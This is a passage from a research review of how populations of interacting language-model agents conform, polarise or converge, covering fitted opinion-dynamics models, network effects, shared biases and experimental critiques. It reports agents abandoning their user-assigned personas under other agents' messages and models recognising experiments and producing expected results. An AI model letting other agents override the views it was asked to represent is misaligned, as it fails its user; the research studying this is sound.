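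Barrie and Törnberg would prefer to test with a game too new for any model to have read about, but they admit that such a game is hard to devise. The lists of opinions partly meet this standard, because they have no players, points or rounds for a model to recognise. Agents followed the majority with these lists too, even when the options were random letters. But training data contains a great deal about people following majorities, so this result doesn't show whether the agents were following a learned habit or recalling a finding.

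## Networks of different agents: when interaction corrects errors and when it spreads bias

In most of the populations described so far, the agents were identical and any agent could meet or read any other. Companies usually give their agents different roles and let each one hear from only a few others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 populations of this kind. Interaction made the agents better at mathematics, but it also tended to move their positions on political statements to the right.

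### Personas and ties

A population usually had 32 agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Some populations answered one of 40 competition mathematics questions, each with one correct and one wrong option. Others agreed or disagreed with one of 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy".

On political questions, each agent had to express the views of a person described in its prompt, such as a very liberal man in his thirties or forties. The profiles came from real survey participants. On mathematics questions, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, so their expertise differed.

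Each agent in the network had ties to a few others, 3.5 on average when the ties were random. Each tie was friendly or unfriendly, which affected only the heading above the neighbour's messages in the prompt. The heading described friendly neighbours as sources the agent tends to agree with, and unfriendly neighbours as sources it tends to disagree with.

In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, voted, and wrote two sentences giving its position and main reason. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. They also voted once before any messages arrived, so this experiment recorded what each agent preferred on its own, which De Marzo and colleagues' lists of opinions did not.

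For mathematics questions, the prompt asked for a gut answer and forbade any working. El and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most over repeated attempts because, as they point out, interaction can't change answers that are fixed. But this selection means the agents started with weak preferences, and models yield most when they are unsure.

### Telling indifference from polarization

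Each agent voted five times per round, and El and colleagues averaged its votes to get its opinion, counting one option as +1 and the other as −1. A three-to-two vote for the +1 option gives an opinion of 0.2, and a unanimous vote for it gives 1. The net opinion is the average opinion of all agents, which is the collective opinion m counted in votes instead of agents. Conviction is the average of the squared opinions, so it measures how consistently agents vote, whichever option they choose.

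Suppose 16 agents each cast three of every five votes for A, and another 16 each cast three of every five for B. The net opinion is 0 and conviction is 0.04, so the group is indifferent. If the first 16 always vote A and the other 16 always vote B, the net opinion is still 0 but conviction is 1, so the group is polarized. A group in consensus has high conviction and a net opinion far from zero.

Conviction rose in all four models on both kinds of question, while indifference became rarer and consensus steadily more common. "Indifferent" is a relative label, because El and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each model so that about a third of its snapshots fell into each class. For GPT-4o-mini on politics, a population counted as indifferent if its conviction was below 0.96, even if 29 agents each voted unanimously and the other three each split their votes four to one.

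### A rule with three couplings

El and colleagues start from an energy function, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is agent i's majority vote, +1 for A or −1 for B. Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie. The ½ is needed because the double sum counts every tie twice. A friendly tie lowers the energy by 1 if the two agents agree and raises it by 1 if they disagree, and an unfriendly tie does the reverse. The last term lowers the energy when agents vote with their own leans, gᵢ.

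Often no set of votes satisfies every tie. Suppose agent 2 is friendly with agents 1 and 3, but they are unfriendly to each other. If all three agree, the unfriendly tie is unsatisfied. If agents 1 and 3 disagree, agent 2 must disagree with one of its friends. According to *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a network avoids this problem in every loop only if it is one friendly group or two friendly camps that are hostile to each other.

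With everyone else's vote fixed, switching agent i from A to B raises the energy by 2(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ). Agents favour lower energy but choose with some randomness, so this gap determines a probability. With w as the weight of one neighbour and gᵢ rescaled to match,

P(A) = σ(w Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function. This version assumes that unfriendly neighbours push as hard as friendly ones pull. Real agents responded differently to the two kinds of tie, so El and colleagues gave them separate weights:

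P(A) = σ(w₊F − w₋U + w₀(F + U) + gᵢ)

F is the number of friendly neighbours on A minus the number on B, and U is the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The weight w₀ is the pull that any neighbour exerts, w₊ is the extra pull of a friendly one, and w₋ is the push of an unfriendly one. A friendly neighbour's total weight is w₀ + w₊ and an unfriendly neighbour's is w₀ − w₋. Only these totals affect the predictions, so two weights would give the same predictions as three.

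For Qwen on mathematics, the fitted values are w₊ = 0.90, w₋ = 0.50 and w₀ = 1.01. Suppose an agent with no lean has three friendly neighbours, two holding A and one holding B, and one unfriendly neighbour holding B, so F = 1 and U = −1. The sum is 0.90 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.40, and the agent picks A with probability 80%. If the unfriendly neighbour switches to A, the sum becomes 0.90 − 0.50 + 2.02 = 2.42 and the probability rises to 92%, even though the agent's prompt says it tends to disagree with that neighbour.

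The total weights show that this is common:

| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o-mini, and only on politics, clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours' views. Two opposing camps need this repulsion to stay apart, unless their members already lean strongly in opposite directions. El and colleagues use the rarity of this repulsion to explain why social pressure favoured consensus over polarization.

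The rule is the two-force model's response curve in different notation, because ½(tanh x + 1) equals σ(2x). Suppose an agent has k neighbours of equal weight w, and their collective opinion is m. Their pulls add up to wkm, so wkm + g = 2β(m + h), which gives β = wk/2 and h = g/(wk). For Qwen on mathematics, with 3.5 neighbours and equal numbers of friendly and unfriendly ties, β is about 2.1, above the threshold of 1 where lasting majorities become possible. This estimate is rough because the mean-field approximation works poorly with so few neighbours, but El and colleagues reached the same conclusion by running the fitted rule at different noise levels. At the fitted level, all four models were in the range where populations settle into consensus or polarization.

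### How well the rule predicts

Agents rarely change their votes, so a forecast of "no change" looks accurate without explaining anything. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They calculated accuracy separately for switches to A, switches to B, stays on A and stays on B, and averaged the four. A forecast of "no change" then scores exactly 50% one step ahead. They fitted the rules on half the questions and tested them on the other half, with these results across the four models:

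| Forecasting rule | One step ahead | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 53–65% |
| Own lean only | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Own lean and the population's average opinion | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| One coupling | 50–78% | 48–69% |
| Three couplings | 75–86% | 61–77% |

Using the ties between agents makes a rule much better at forecasting which agent will switch next. Over a full run, the rule loses much of this advantage because it has to work from its own earlier forecasts. For Gemma on mathematics, in networks the rule had not seen, it scored 68.4%, against 68.3% for the average-opinion rule. By plain accuracy, the average-opinion rule did better over full mathematics runs for both Gemma and Qwen.

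The three-coupling rule also worked on new kinds of network. El and colleagues fitted it to GPT-4o-mini agents in random networks and tested it on other random networks, square and triangular grids, and networks with a more regular structure. Its predictions scored 85% to 98% one step ahead and 60% to 89% over full runs.

A further test used newer models in a population of 64, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash. Predicting one step ahead, the rule scored 82% on politics and 80% on mathematics. Over full runs, it scored 70% on politics and 67% on mathematics, where the average-opinion rule did better at 71%. This test is weaker evidence than the rest because it used the same network for fitting and testing, and only one run per question.

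El and colleagues ran every combination of personas, network and question four times. The repeats often ended differently. For instance, one population stayed split while another with the same setup converged. So no rule based only on the setup could reliably predict the outcome of a single run. The fitted rule did reproduce the overall mix of outcomes. El and colleagues sorted runs into five types, such as "stayed split" and "switched majority", and the predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. A developer could use such a rule to estimate how many of a hundred populations would overturn their first majority.

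### Better at mathematics, further right on politics

On mathematics, interaction moved populations of all four models from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. The improvement was strong for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen.

On politics, three of the four models drifted to the right:

| Model | Populations leaning right before interaction | After eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
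|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | Slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

These figures are based on 12 statements. Agreeing was the left-leaning answer to six of them and the right-leaning answer to the other six, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the drift.

The drift is misalignment in the sense that the populations moved away from what their agents chose alone. It is not evidence of whether left or right is closer to human values. But these agents also had instructions to speak for particular people. If a personal assistant reports a different view because of what other assistants wrote, it fails its user, whether that view moved left or right.

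Conformity alone could have raised Gemma's 75% to 96% by strengthening existing majorities. But it can't explain why GPT-4o-mini populations moved right even though most started on the left, or why many wrong majorities gave way on mathematics. Something else must also have pushed agents in a particular direction, such as more persuasive messages on one side or a lean that appears only once agents read messages, like the lean towards M in the naming game.

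Llama populations also drifted away from one of the two answer labels for a reason unrelated to content. On mathematics, the share favouring that label fell from 39% to 16%, although each label marked the correct answer equally often.

### Do correct agents have more influence?

To explain the improvement on mathematics, El and colleagues fitted separate weights for neighbours who were currently right and currently wrong. For Qwen, a friendly neighbour had a total weight of 2.04 when right and 1.78 when wrong, compared with 0.61 and 0.21 for an unfriendly neighbour. In all four models, neighbours had more weight when they were right, and El and colleagues conclude that correct agents have the most influence.

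The formula gives identical predictions if correct neighbours have no special influence and each agent instead gets a small push towards the right answer for every neighbour it has, whatever that neighbour says. A pull of 2.04 towards the truth from a correct friend and 1.78 away from it from a mistaken one is equivalent to a pull of 1.91 in both cases, plus a constant push of 0.13 towards the truth. For an unfriendly neighbour, the pull is 0.41 and the push is 0.20. With two friendly and two unfriendly neighbours whose pulls cancel out, these pushes would make an agent right 66% of the time.

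An agent's own knowledge could supply that push. The fitted lean g depends only on a rough numerical summary of the persona and the question, so it probably misses much of the agent's sense of which answer is right. The fit would then attribute the effect of that knowledge to the correct neighbours. Correct messages may also be more persuasive, because it is easier to give a good reason for a right answer. Experimenters could test this by showing agents their neighbours' votes without the reasons.

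The messages may also have let agents do some of the reasoning that the prompt forbade. El and colleagues note that language models often do better with more computation and that interaction probably helps in a similar way. If so, a single agent allowed to reason through the problem might improve just as much.

Whichever explanation is right, these results contradict the general claim that interaction harms alignment. Interaction seems to strengthen whatever agents lean towards once they read one another. On these mathematics questions they mostly leaned towards the truth, but on politics there is no reason to expect their leaning to match what users want. Interaction doesn't always favour the truth even on factual questions. In Dhayalkar's measurements, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models gained about as much confidence from an exchange when the claim was false as when it was true, and their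 populations ended up believing both true and false claims.

El and colleagues' populations also started from their own votes, not from the near-unanimous wrong majorities in which De Marzo and colleagues found traps. The fitted weights suggest that truth-seeking would not free a population from such a trap. If two friendly and two unfriendly neighbours all give the wrong answer, a Qwen agent with no lean gives the right one only about 2% of the time.

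### What the network changes

Dhayalkar argues that the structure of the network hardly affects what agents end up believing. In his simulations of 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the population's final average belief. He also ran real populations of 12 agents in four kinds of network. Changing the network moved their final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The wording of messages also had a larger effect than the network. Simulated populations of Qwen2.5 3B ended at an average belief of 0.30 when agents stated their opinions assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

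Other studies partly agree. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini agents reached agreement faster and more completely in denser random networks, but biases from training strongly influenced what they agreed on. Passaro and colleagues found that naming-game populations took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent had only four fixed partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that they compared, the word that agents usually settled on was the same in every network.

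Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In populations of 10,000 where any agent could meet any other, the agents always settled on "she" over "he", but when each had four fixed partners, they settled on "he" 95% of the time. Fixed partners also allowed large Llama populations to agree on "old" or "young", which they never did when everyone could meet. That effect disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled partners before every encounter, so it depends on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

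Network structure matters much more when some agents are committed. In Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, a few hubs had dozens of ties, while about half the agents had four or five. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest ties. Hubs had about twelve times as many encounters as the least connected agents, so a few committed hubs took part in a large share of the other agents' encounters.

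Even randomly placed committed agents were often more effective in sparse networks. When each agent had four partners, committed agents had to make up 13% of the population to overturn Phi-4's strong convention, compared with 29% when any two agents could interact. For Llama, the threshold was higher in the sparse network, at 31% compared with 24%. For some models, a test in which any two agents can interact may therefore overstate how robust a population is.

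Dhayalkar's committed agents achieved far less. When 10% of the population firmly held the true answer, the final average belief moved by at most 0.15, and the committed agents mainly prevented agreement. This is probably because his populations have no second stable state to move to, while Passaro and colleagues' populations usually have two. Dhayalkar's advice to designers that the choice between networks hardly matters is therefore too broad.

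Networks can also vary in homophily, which is how often like-minded agents are connected. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents debated in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held an opinion on a seven-point scale and moved one step toward its opponent if it accepted the opponent's argument, or one step away if it rejected it.

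Evenly split populations of Llama 3.2 3B agents moved towards "same ship" unless all ties joined like-minded agents. When 90% of agents started out strongly disagreeing, most still ended up agreeing if every tie joined opposite sides, because members of the majority heard only from the minority. With more mixed ties, most agents still disagreed at the end. That outcome counts as misalignment if the standard is where evenly split populations end up, although the puzzle has no right answer.

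Opinions in populations of Gemma 3 4B agents barely shifted in any network until Cau and colleagues added the neighbours' opinions to the prompt. Then, when every tie linked agents with opposing opinions, even a 10% minority won over much of the population. Cau and colleagues used one puzzle and one network for each level of homophily, so some of the differences between levels may come from the particular networks.

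More contact doesn't always produce more agreement. In *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Llama 2 agents to name the prettiest flower and let each one talk only to those with the most similar answers. When each agent had only a few contacts, the population split into separate groups that never merged. Agents typically settled on a single answer when each could talk to about half the population. When each could talk to nearly everyone, several groups often remained after 80 steps, and agents were still moving between them. This happened most when agents often heard their own answers repeated back, because those exchanges introduced no new opinion.

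## Telling social influence from a shared bias

When fifty copies of one model settle on the same option, they may have influenced one another, or they may each have favoured that option regardless of what the others said. The group's answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the agents influence one another, a developer can change the outcome by keeping them apart while they answer or changing who hears from whom. If they share a bias, isolating them won't reduce their agreement, so the developer has to change the model or the prompt, or add a judge with different biases.

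The cause of agreement also determines which kind of misalignment is possible. If agents agree only because of a shared bias, each still gives the answer it prefers alone, so testing one agent would reveal the group's answer, though that answer may still conflict with human values. But agents that influence one another can settle on a position that no test of a single agent would reveal.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

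Many systems ask several agents the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and five agents that are each right 70% of the time all say yes. If their errors are independent, the probability that yes is correct is 99%. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, their five answers count as one, and the probability is only 70%.

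It is also 70% if the first agent works out an answer and the other four copy it. So influence doesn't make agreement informative either, unless the agents bring different information or arguments to the discussion.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that agreement and accuracy can be only loosely connected. When prompts described the relations between the agents as entirely negative, open-weight models reached consensus on difficult exam questions 41% to 54% less often than they did with no description of relations, but their accuracy fell by only 8% to 14%. Most of the lost agreement had apparently contributed little to accuracy.

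### A grid of agents that answer yes or no

De Nobili (2026) tried to measure the two causes separately in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. He placed identical agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that each had four nearest neighbours. Each agent's state was "yes" or "no". On its turn, an agent read its neighbours' states and answered the question "What state would you like to have?" He used three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, on grids of 100 to 1,225 agents.

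To expose the models' general preference for "yes", De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half the runs, both in what the agents read and in how he recorded their replies. If the agents had only followed their neighbours, the winning state would have been random. But Llama and Phi-4-mini populations ended on one state with the normal labels and on the opposite state with the swapped ones, so the same word won both times.

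Averaging the two halves cancels the preference in some of the group statistics, but it doesn't remove the preference from any single run. De Nobili therefore also fitted a formula to the individual answers:

P(yes) = σ(2(f + c·d))

Here d is the number of neighbours on "yes" minus the number on "no", and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The coupling c measures the pull of one neighbour, and the field f measures the bias. The table shows the estimates at the lowest temperature for which he gives a figure.

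| Model | Coupling (c) | Field (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 0 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1–0.2 | 1.3 |

The formula predicts that a Llama agent will still answer "yes" 94% of the time when all four neighbours answer "no". Phi-4-mini agents hardly reacted to their neighbours. Their bias nearly vanished once the sampling temperature reached about 0.3, and so did their agreement, because there was no coupling to maintain it. De Nobili calls this kind of agreement "consensus by shared preference".

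The Mistral estimates are the least reliable. If De Nobili had only swapped the two words, the results with normal and swapped labels should have been mirror images, however strong Mistral's preference. Instead, at a temperature of 1.2, the collective opinion was about +1 with normal labels and −0.5 with swapped ones. De Nobili attributes this asymmetry to the strength of Mistral's bias, but more likely the swap changed something else in the prompt, or the runs were too few or too short.

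### Why larger models gave a different result

De Nobili's estimates seem to contradict the finding that conformity can trap populations. Converting them into the two-force model helps explain why. The conversion is approximate and is not De Nobili's. Using the same method as for El and colleagues' rule, it gives β = 4c and h = f/4c with four neighbours. For Llama, β is about 1.4 and h is about 2. At that conformity strength (β), a trap can exist only if the bias (h) is below about 0.11, so these agents are far outside the metastable region of the phase diagram.

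The conversion probably overstates the neighbours' influence. In the mean-field approximation, an unbiased population can sustain a majority once c exceeds 0.25. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, the exact threshold is about 0.44. Llama's c is 0.35, above the mean-field threshold but below the exact one, so its agents would probably fail to sustain a majority even without their bias.

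De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on the gender pair. Its populations moved to gender self-identification from every starting split, but those of Gemma 3 27B, which conforms more strongly, did not. So the two studies' results are compatible for the one model they both used.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also found this contrast. Most open-source models reached consensus less often than people and followed the majority less clearly, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed it more strictly than people did.

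Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the questions differed too. De Nobili's agents chose between "yes" and "no" with no topic, so his study started with one of the largest biases available. De Marzo and colleagues used named opinions, and the models were nearly indifferent between some of them.

De Nobili advises developers to treat consensus among current open-weight models, under minimal prompting, as one agent's opinion amplified. This advice is too broad, since it covers Gemma 3 27B, whose populations are often open to traps. He also proposes measuring reliability by f/c, the ratio of the bias to the pull of a single neighbour, and suggests that agreement becomes informative when the ratio falls to about 1. But a low ratio could mean that the agents copy one another. The ratio also doesn't account for the combined pull of several neighbours. Llama's ratio is 8,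 but its bias is only twice the pull of four neighbours combined.

### Influence on a scale from 0 to 100

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured influence in models that were then close to the frontier. Each agent held an opinion between 0 and 100 and read one neighbour's opinion. Yang varied the neighbour's opinion and fitted a straight line to the agent's updated opinion. The slope is the coupling gain, γ, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion.

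The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. A 40-point rise in the neighbour's opinion therefore raises a DeepSeek agent's answer by about 17 points and a Claude agent's by 6. Rewording the prompt barely changed these gains.

Yang then replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number. The gain hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude. As with Hu and Qu's unattributed answers, the agents may be responding more to text in the prompt than to a peer. Even so, one agent's output still changes another's answer.

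### Changing where the group starts

Social influence or a shared bias could lead an evenly split group to end on A. To tell them apart, Yang starts groups at different average opinions and checks whether the final average follows the starting one.

Yang's model treats an agent's new opinion as a weighted average. The neighbours' current opinions have weight γ, the model prior p has weight q, and the agent's own starting opinion has the rest. If all agents are equally influential, the group's average stops changing when

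end = γ·end + q·p + (1 − γ − q)·start

Solving for the end point gives

end = (1 − κ)·start + κ·p, where κ = q/(1 − γ)

The neighbours' pulls cancel out in the average, so κ is the prior's share of the remaining weight. If γ = 0.4, q = 0.3 and the prior is 10, then κ is 0.5, and groups that start at 20, 50 and 80 end at 15, 30 and 45. A regression of final on starting opinion then has a slope of 0.5. The slope would be 1 without any prior, because the groups would end where they began, and 0 if the prior alone determined the outcome, because all three would end at 10.

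On the claim that the Earth is flat, the slope for Claude groups was −0.07, which puts κ at about 1. Claude agents answered about 2 when alone, and the groups started at an average of 48. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −46 points, and Yang measured −46.2. The table gives the average shifts for three of the six claims.

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
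| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

All four models kept the starting average on debatable claims, but on settled facts the prior determined the outcome in only some of them. Yang uses this finding to correct a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which attributed agents' convergence on scientific fact to a general bias towards accuracy.

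A prior near 0 complicates things because opinions can't go below 0, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water (71%). Qwen groups reached that value whether they started at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups had slopes of 1.01, so those that started at 15 stayed near 15.

Yang calls the first pattern an artifact and the second real averaging. Those labels are useful for judging whether a group dynamic is genuine, but someone interested in alignment might well prefer the artifact. The Qwen groups recovered the truth after a bad start, while the Gemini groups stayed about halfway to believing in a flat Earth. If alignment training gives a model a strong and good prior, that prior protects the group.

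A slope of 1 doesn't prove that influence occurred, either, because a group in which nobody changes their mind also keeps its starting average. Telling influence from no change requires checking whether the agents' opinions moved closer together.

The length of the run also matters. The formula assumes that agents stay attached to their starting opinions, but in free-text discussions Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents held on to their most recent opinions instead. Then even a weak prior eventually overrides the starting opinions. A 10% pull toward the prior each round would reduce the slope to 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty, so a slope somewhat below 1 in a short run may mean that the prior would dominate in a longer one.

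The straight line is also better suited to opinions that come in degrees than to choices between two options. In the two-force model, a trap would appear as a jump, because every group that starts below the dividing point would end on B and every group that starts above it would end on A.

### Why one neighbour is a poor guide to a group

Yang also had groups of six agents argue in free text for four rounds. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed by the end, with opinions spread over an average of 3.0 points for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups remained 59 to 76 points apart. Ranking the models by coupling gain gives almost the reverse order, since DeepSeek agents yielded most to a single neighbour and Claude and GPT-5.5 agents yielded least.

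A measurement taken in a group worked better. Yang showed one agent the written views of a group whose opinions centred on a different position from its own, and recorded how far the agent moved towards them. This group pull was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but no more than 0.01 for the other three models. The models divided the same way in groups of ten and in sparser networks, although the sparse networks converged less.

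Across 16 models, group pull correlated at −0.70 with the final spread of opinion, so groups with a stronger pull usually ended closer together. Group pull accounts for about half of the variation in final spread between models. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, with a strong pull but little convergence.

The reversal is surprising because in most models of opinion dynamics each neighbour adds to the influence on an agent, so five neighbours who agree should move it at least as far as one does. This held when the neighbours gave only numbers. Going from one neighbour to five raised Claude's gain from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67.

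It failed with written arguments, where DeepSeek had a gain of 0.27 for one argument and almost none for a group. Yang suggests that agents may give weight to a group only if its members agree, but didn't test this directly. The general claim that models more subject to one kind of influence tend to be less subject to the other is also weaker than it appears from the five-model comparison. Over 15 models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.48, which could be chance (p = 0.07).

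A response curve has to be measured under the conditions in which the agents will work, with the same number of peers and the same kind of message. De Marzo and colleagues' lists met this requirement. Dhayalkar measured agents in exchanges with a single peer. Those measurements suit his simulations, where agents also meet in pairs, but may not carry over to agents that read several arguments at once.

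### Running the group without the discussion

Another way to find out what the discussion contributed is to leave it out. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave each of ten agents a one-sentence persona and a starting stance on government subsidies for electric vehicles. Stances ranged from −1 to +1. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read all the statements from the previous round, wrote its own, and then answered a six-item survey. Three items favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score zero.

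In the control runs, the agents had the same personas, answered the same survey and saw their own earlier answers, but didn't write or read any statements. The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' stances after 20 rounds, for personas with firm but not fully committed views. The standard deviation started at 0.47 in every case.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
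| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5 agents reached near-agreement in their discussions, but they converged just as much without hearing from anyone, so the discussions alone would give an exaggerated picture of social influence. GPT-4.1 agents drifted further apart without discussion, so discussion had a larger effect than the modest fall from 0.47 to 0.34 suggests. Claude Sonnet 5 agents converged less when they could talk than when they couldn't.

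More committed personas gave clearer evidence of influence. Each group had five agents strongly for subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considered them a moral necessity, and five strongly against. Without discussion, every agent in all five models kept its assigned side. With discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents kept theirs. About 20% switched sides, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and all GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents kept their side.

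Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift". They measure alignment against the persona in the prompt, so an agent that drifts has stopped doing what its user asked, whether or not its new stance is closer to human values. Part of the movement was again not social, since Claude Opus 5 agents moved by 0.51 on average with discussion and by 0.26 without it.

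In the control, agents neither write statements nor read each other's, which leaves some doubt about which of the two changes their answers. Writing an argument could change an agent's later answers even if nobody replied. A control in which agents write statements that nobody else reads would settle this.

### Separating the pulls within a conversation

Experimenters can also estimate influence and bias from the same conversations if they vary the starting opinions enough. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had two agents argue for five rounds about 12 statements, ranging from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. The experiment covered every combination of five starting opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

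Their statistical model splits each change of opinion into four parts:

- **Interaction** moves an agent towards its partner, in proportion to the distance between them.
- **Topic bias** moves it towards the position that the model favours on that subject.
- **Agreement bias** moves it towards agreeing with the statement, whatever the statement is.
- **Anchoring** moves the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening position.

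Varying the agents' starting opinions makes it possible to separate social influence from bias. If both agents start out strongly disagreeing with a statement, they have no difference of opinion for interaction to reduce, so any shared movement has to come from bias. Brockers and colleagues also asked about each statement in a negated form. An agent with a topic bias should agree that climate change is important and disagree that it is not important, while an agent with an agreement bias will tend to accept both statements.

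In all six models, topic bias on its own explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor. Agreement bias was about as strong as interaction in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In those two, the most capable of the six, interaction tended to be stronger than topic bias.

This is weak evidence that more capable models are more open to influence. Brockers and colleagues point out that those two models also changed their opinions least. Interaction made up a larger share of the change partly because their biases were small, and the models differed in several ways besides capability.

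They also checked that topic bias comes from the model by training versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages with different views on climate change. The position that attracted each version's agents shifted towards the views in its training messages. A developer could presumably shift a harmful shared bias in the same way, but a careless or malicious developer could also create one.

### When the agents recognise the experiment

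Knowledge of psychology can be a shared bias too. If every copy of a model recognises a famous experiment and knows the expected result, they can all produce it without influencing one another. The dispute over data leakage in the naming game was about one such case, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends the objection to the whole field of simulated societies.

The title stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, respond to one another's actual output, and remember earlier rounds. Researchers should control them as little as possible, keep them unaware of the experiment's aim, and compare the results with realistic data about people. An audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers found that 91% broke at least one requirement.

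Six recent models read the instructions for these simulations and correctly named the aim in 65% of cases. Experiments on conformity and peer influence were especially easy to recognise. In about 84% of the ones that the audit could assess, at least half of the models identified the aim.

The researchers behind the audit then repeated five experiments with the cues removed:

- In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.
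- Another experiment had reported that agents' friendships and enmities settle into the patterns that balance theory predicts. Some agents named the theory in their reasoning. When they had to infer relationships from conversation, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34%.
- In a study of herding, agents changed their answers less often when they learned their peers' views through conversation instead of from a list.
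- Messages passed down a chain of agents became distorted faster once the prompt no longer asked for accuracy.
- An experiment on how social networks grow produced much the same pattern as before.

These results show that wording can create an apparently social effect, but not that the cause is always agents recognizing the experiment. The fake-news prompt gave agents a direct order, which is a different problem from agents guessing the experiment's aim. In the herding study, a conversation may also convey the peers' answers less clearly than a list does, so agents might yield less even if their training data included no such experiments. The repeats also used old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while answering the experiment's questions.

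*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its requirements to claims about human society and exempts studies of how a collection of machines behaves. The exemption covers most of the work on traps, tipping points and group size by De Marzo, Flint, Passaro and their colleagues, as well as De Nobili's grid. The critique still applies when someone uses these studies to draw conclusions about people, for example by comparing agents' group sizes with Dunbar's number or suggesting that naming games show how human conventions form. Bin Tareaf meets at least the requirement for realism, because he compared his agents with data on people.

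Experiments with invented peers, such as those by Zhu, Weng, Soffer, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, would count as having no interaction. This is a serious objection for studying how human groups behave, but it matters less for measuring how one agent responds to text from others.

An agent that recognises Asch's experiment could still distort results about machines. It might conform because Asch's subjects did, or resist because it knows the majority is wrong, and in ordinary work it might do neither. But recognition can't easily explain the central finding of De Marzo and colleagues, because only some topics could trap a population even though the prompt had the same form for every topic.

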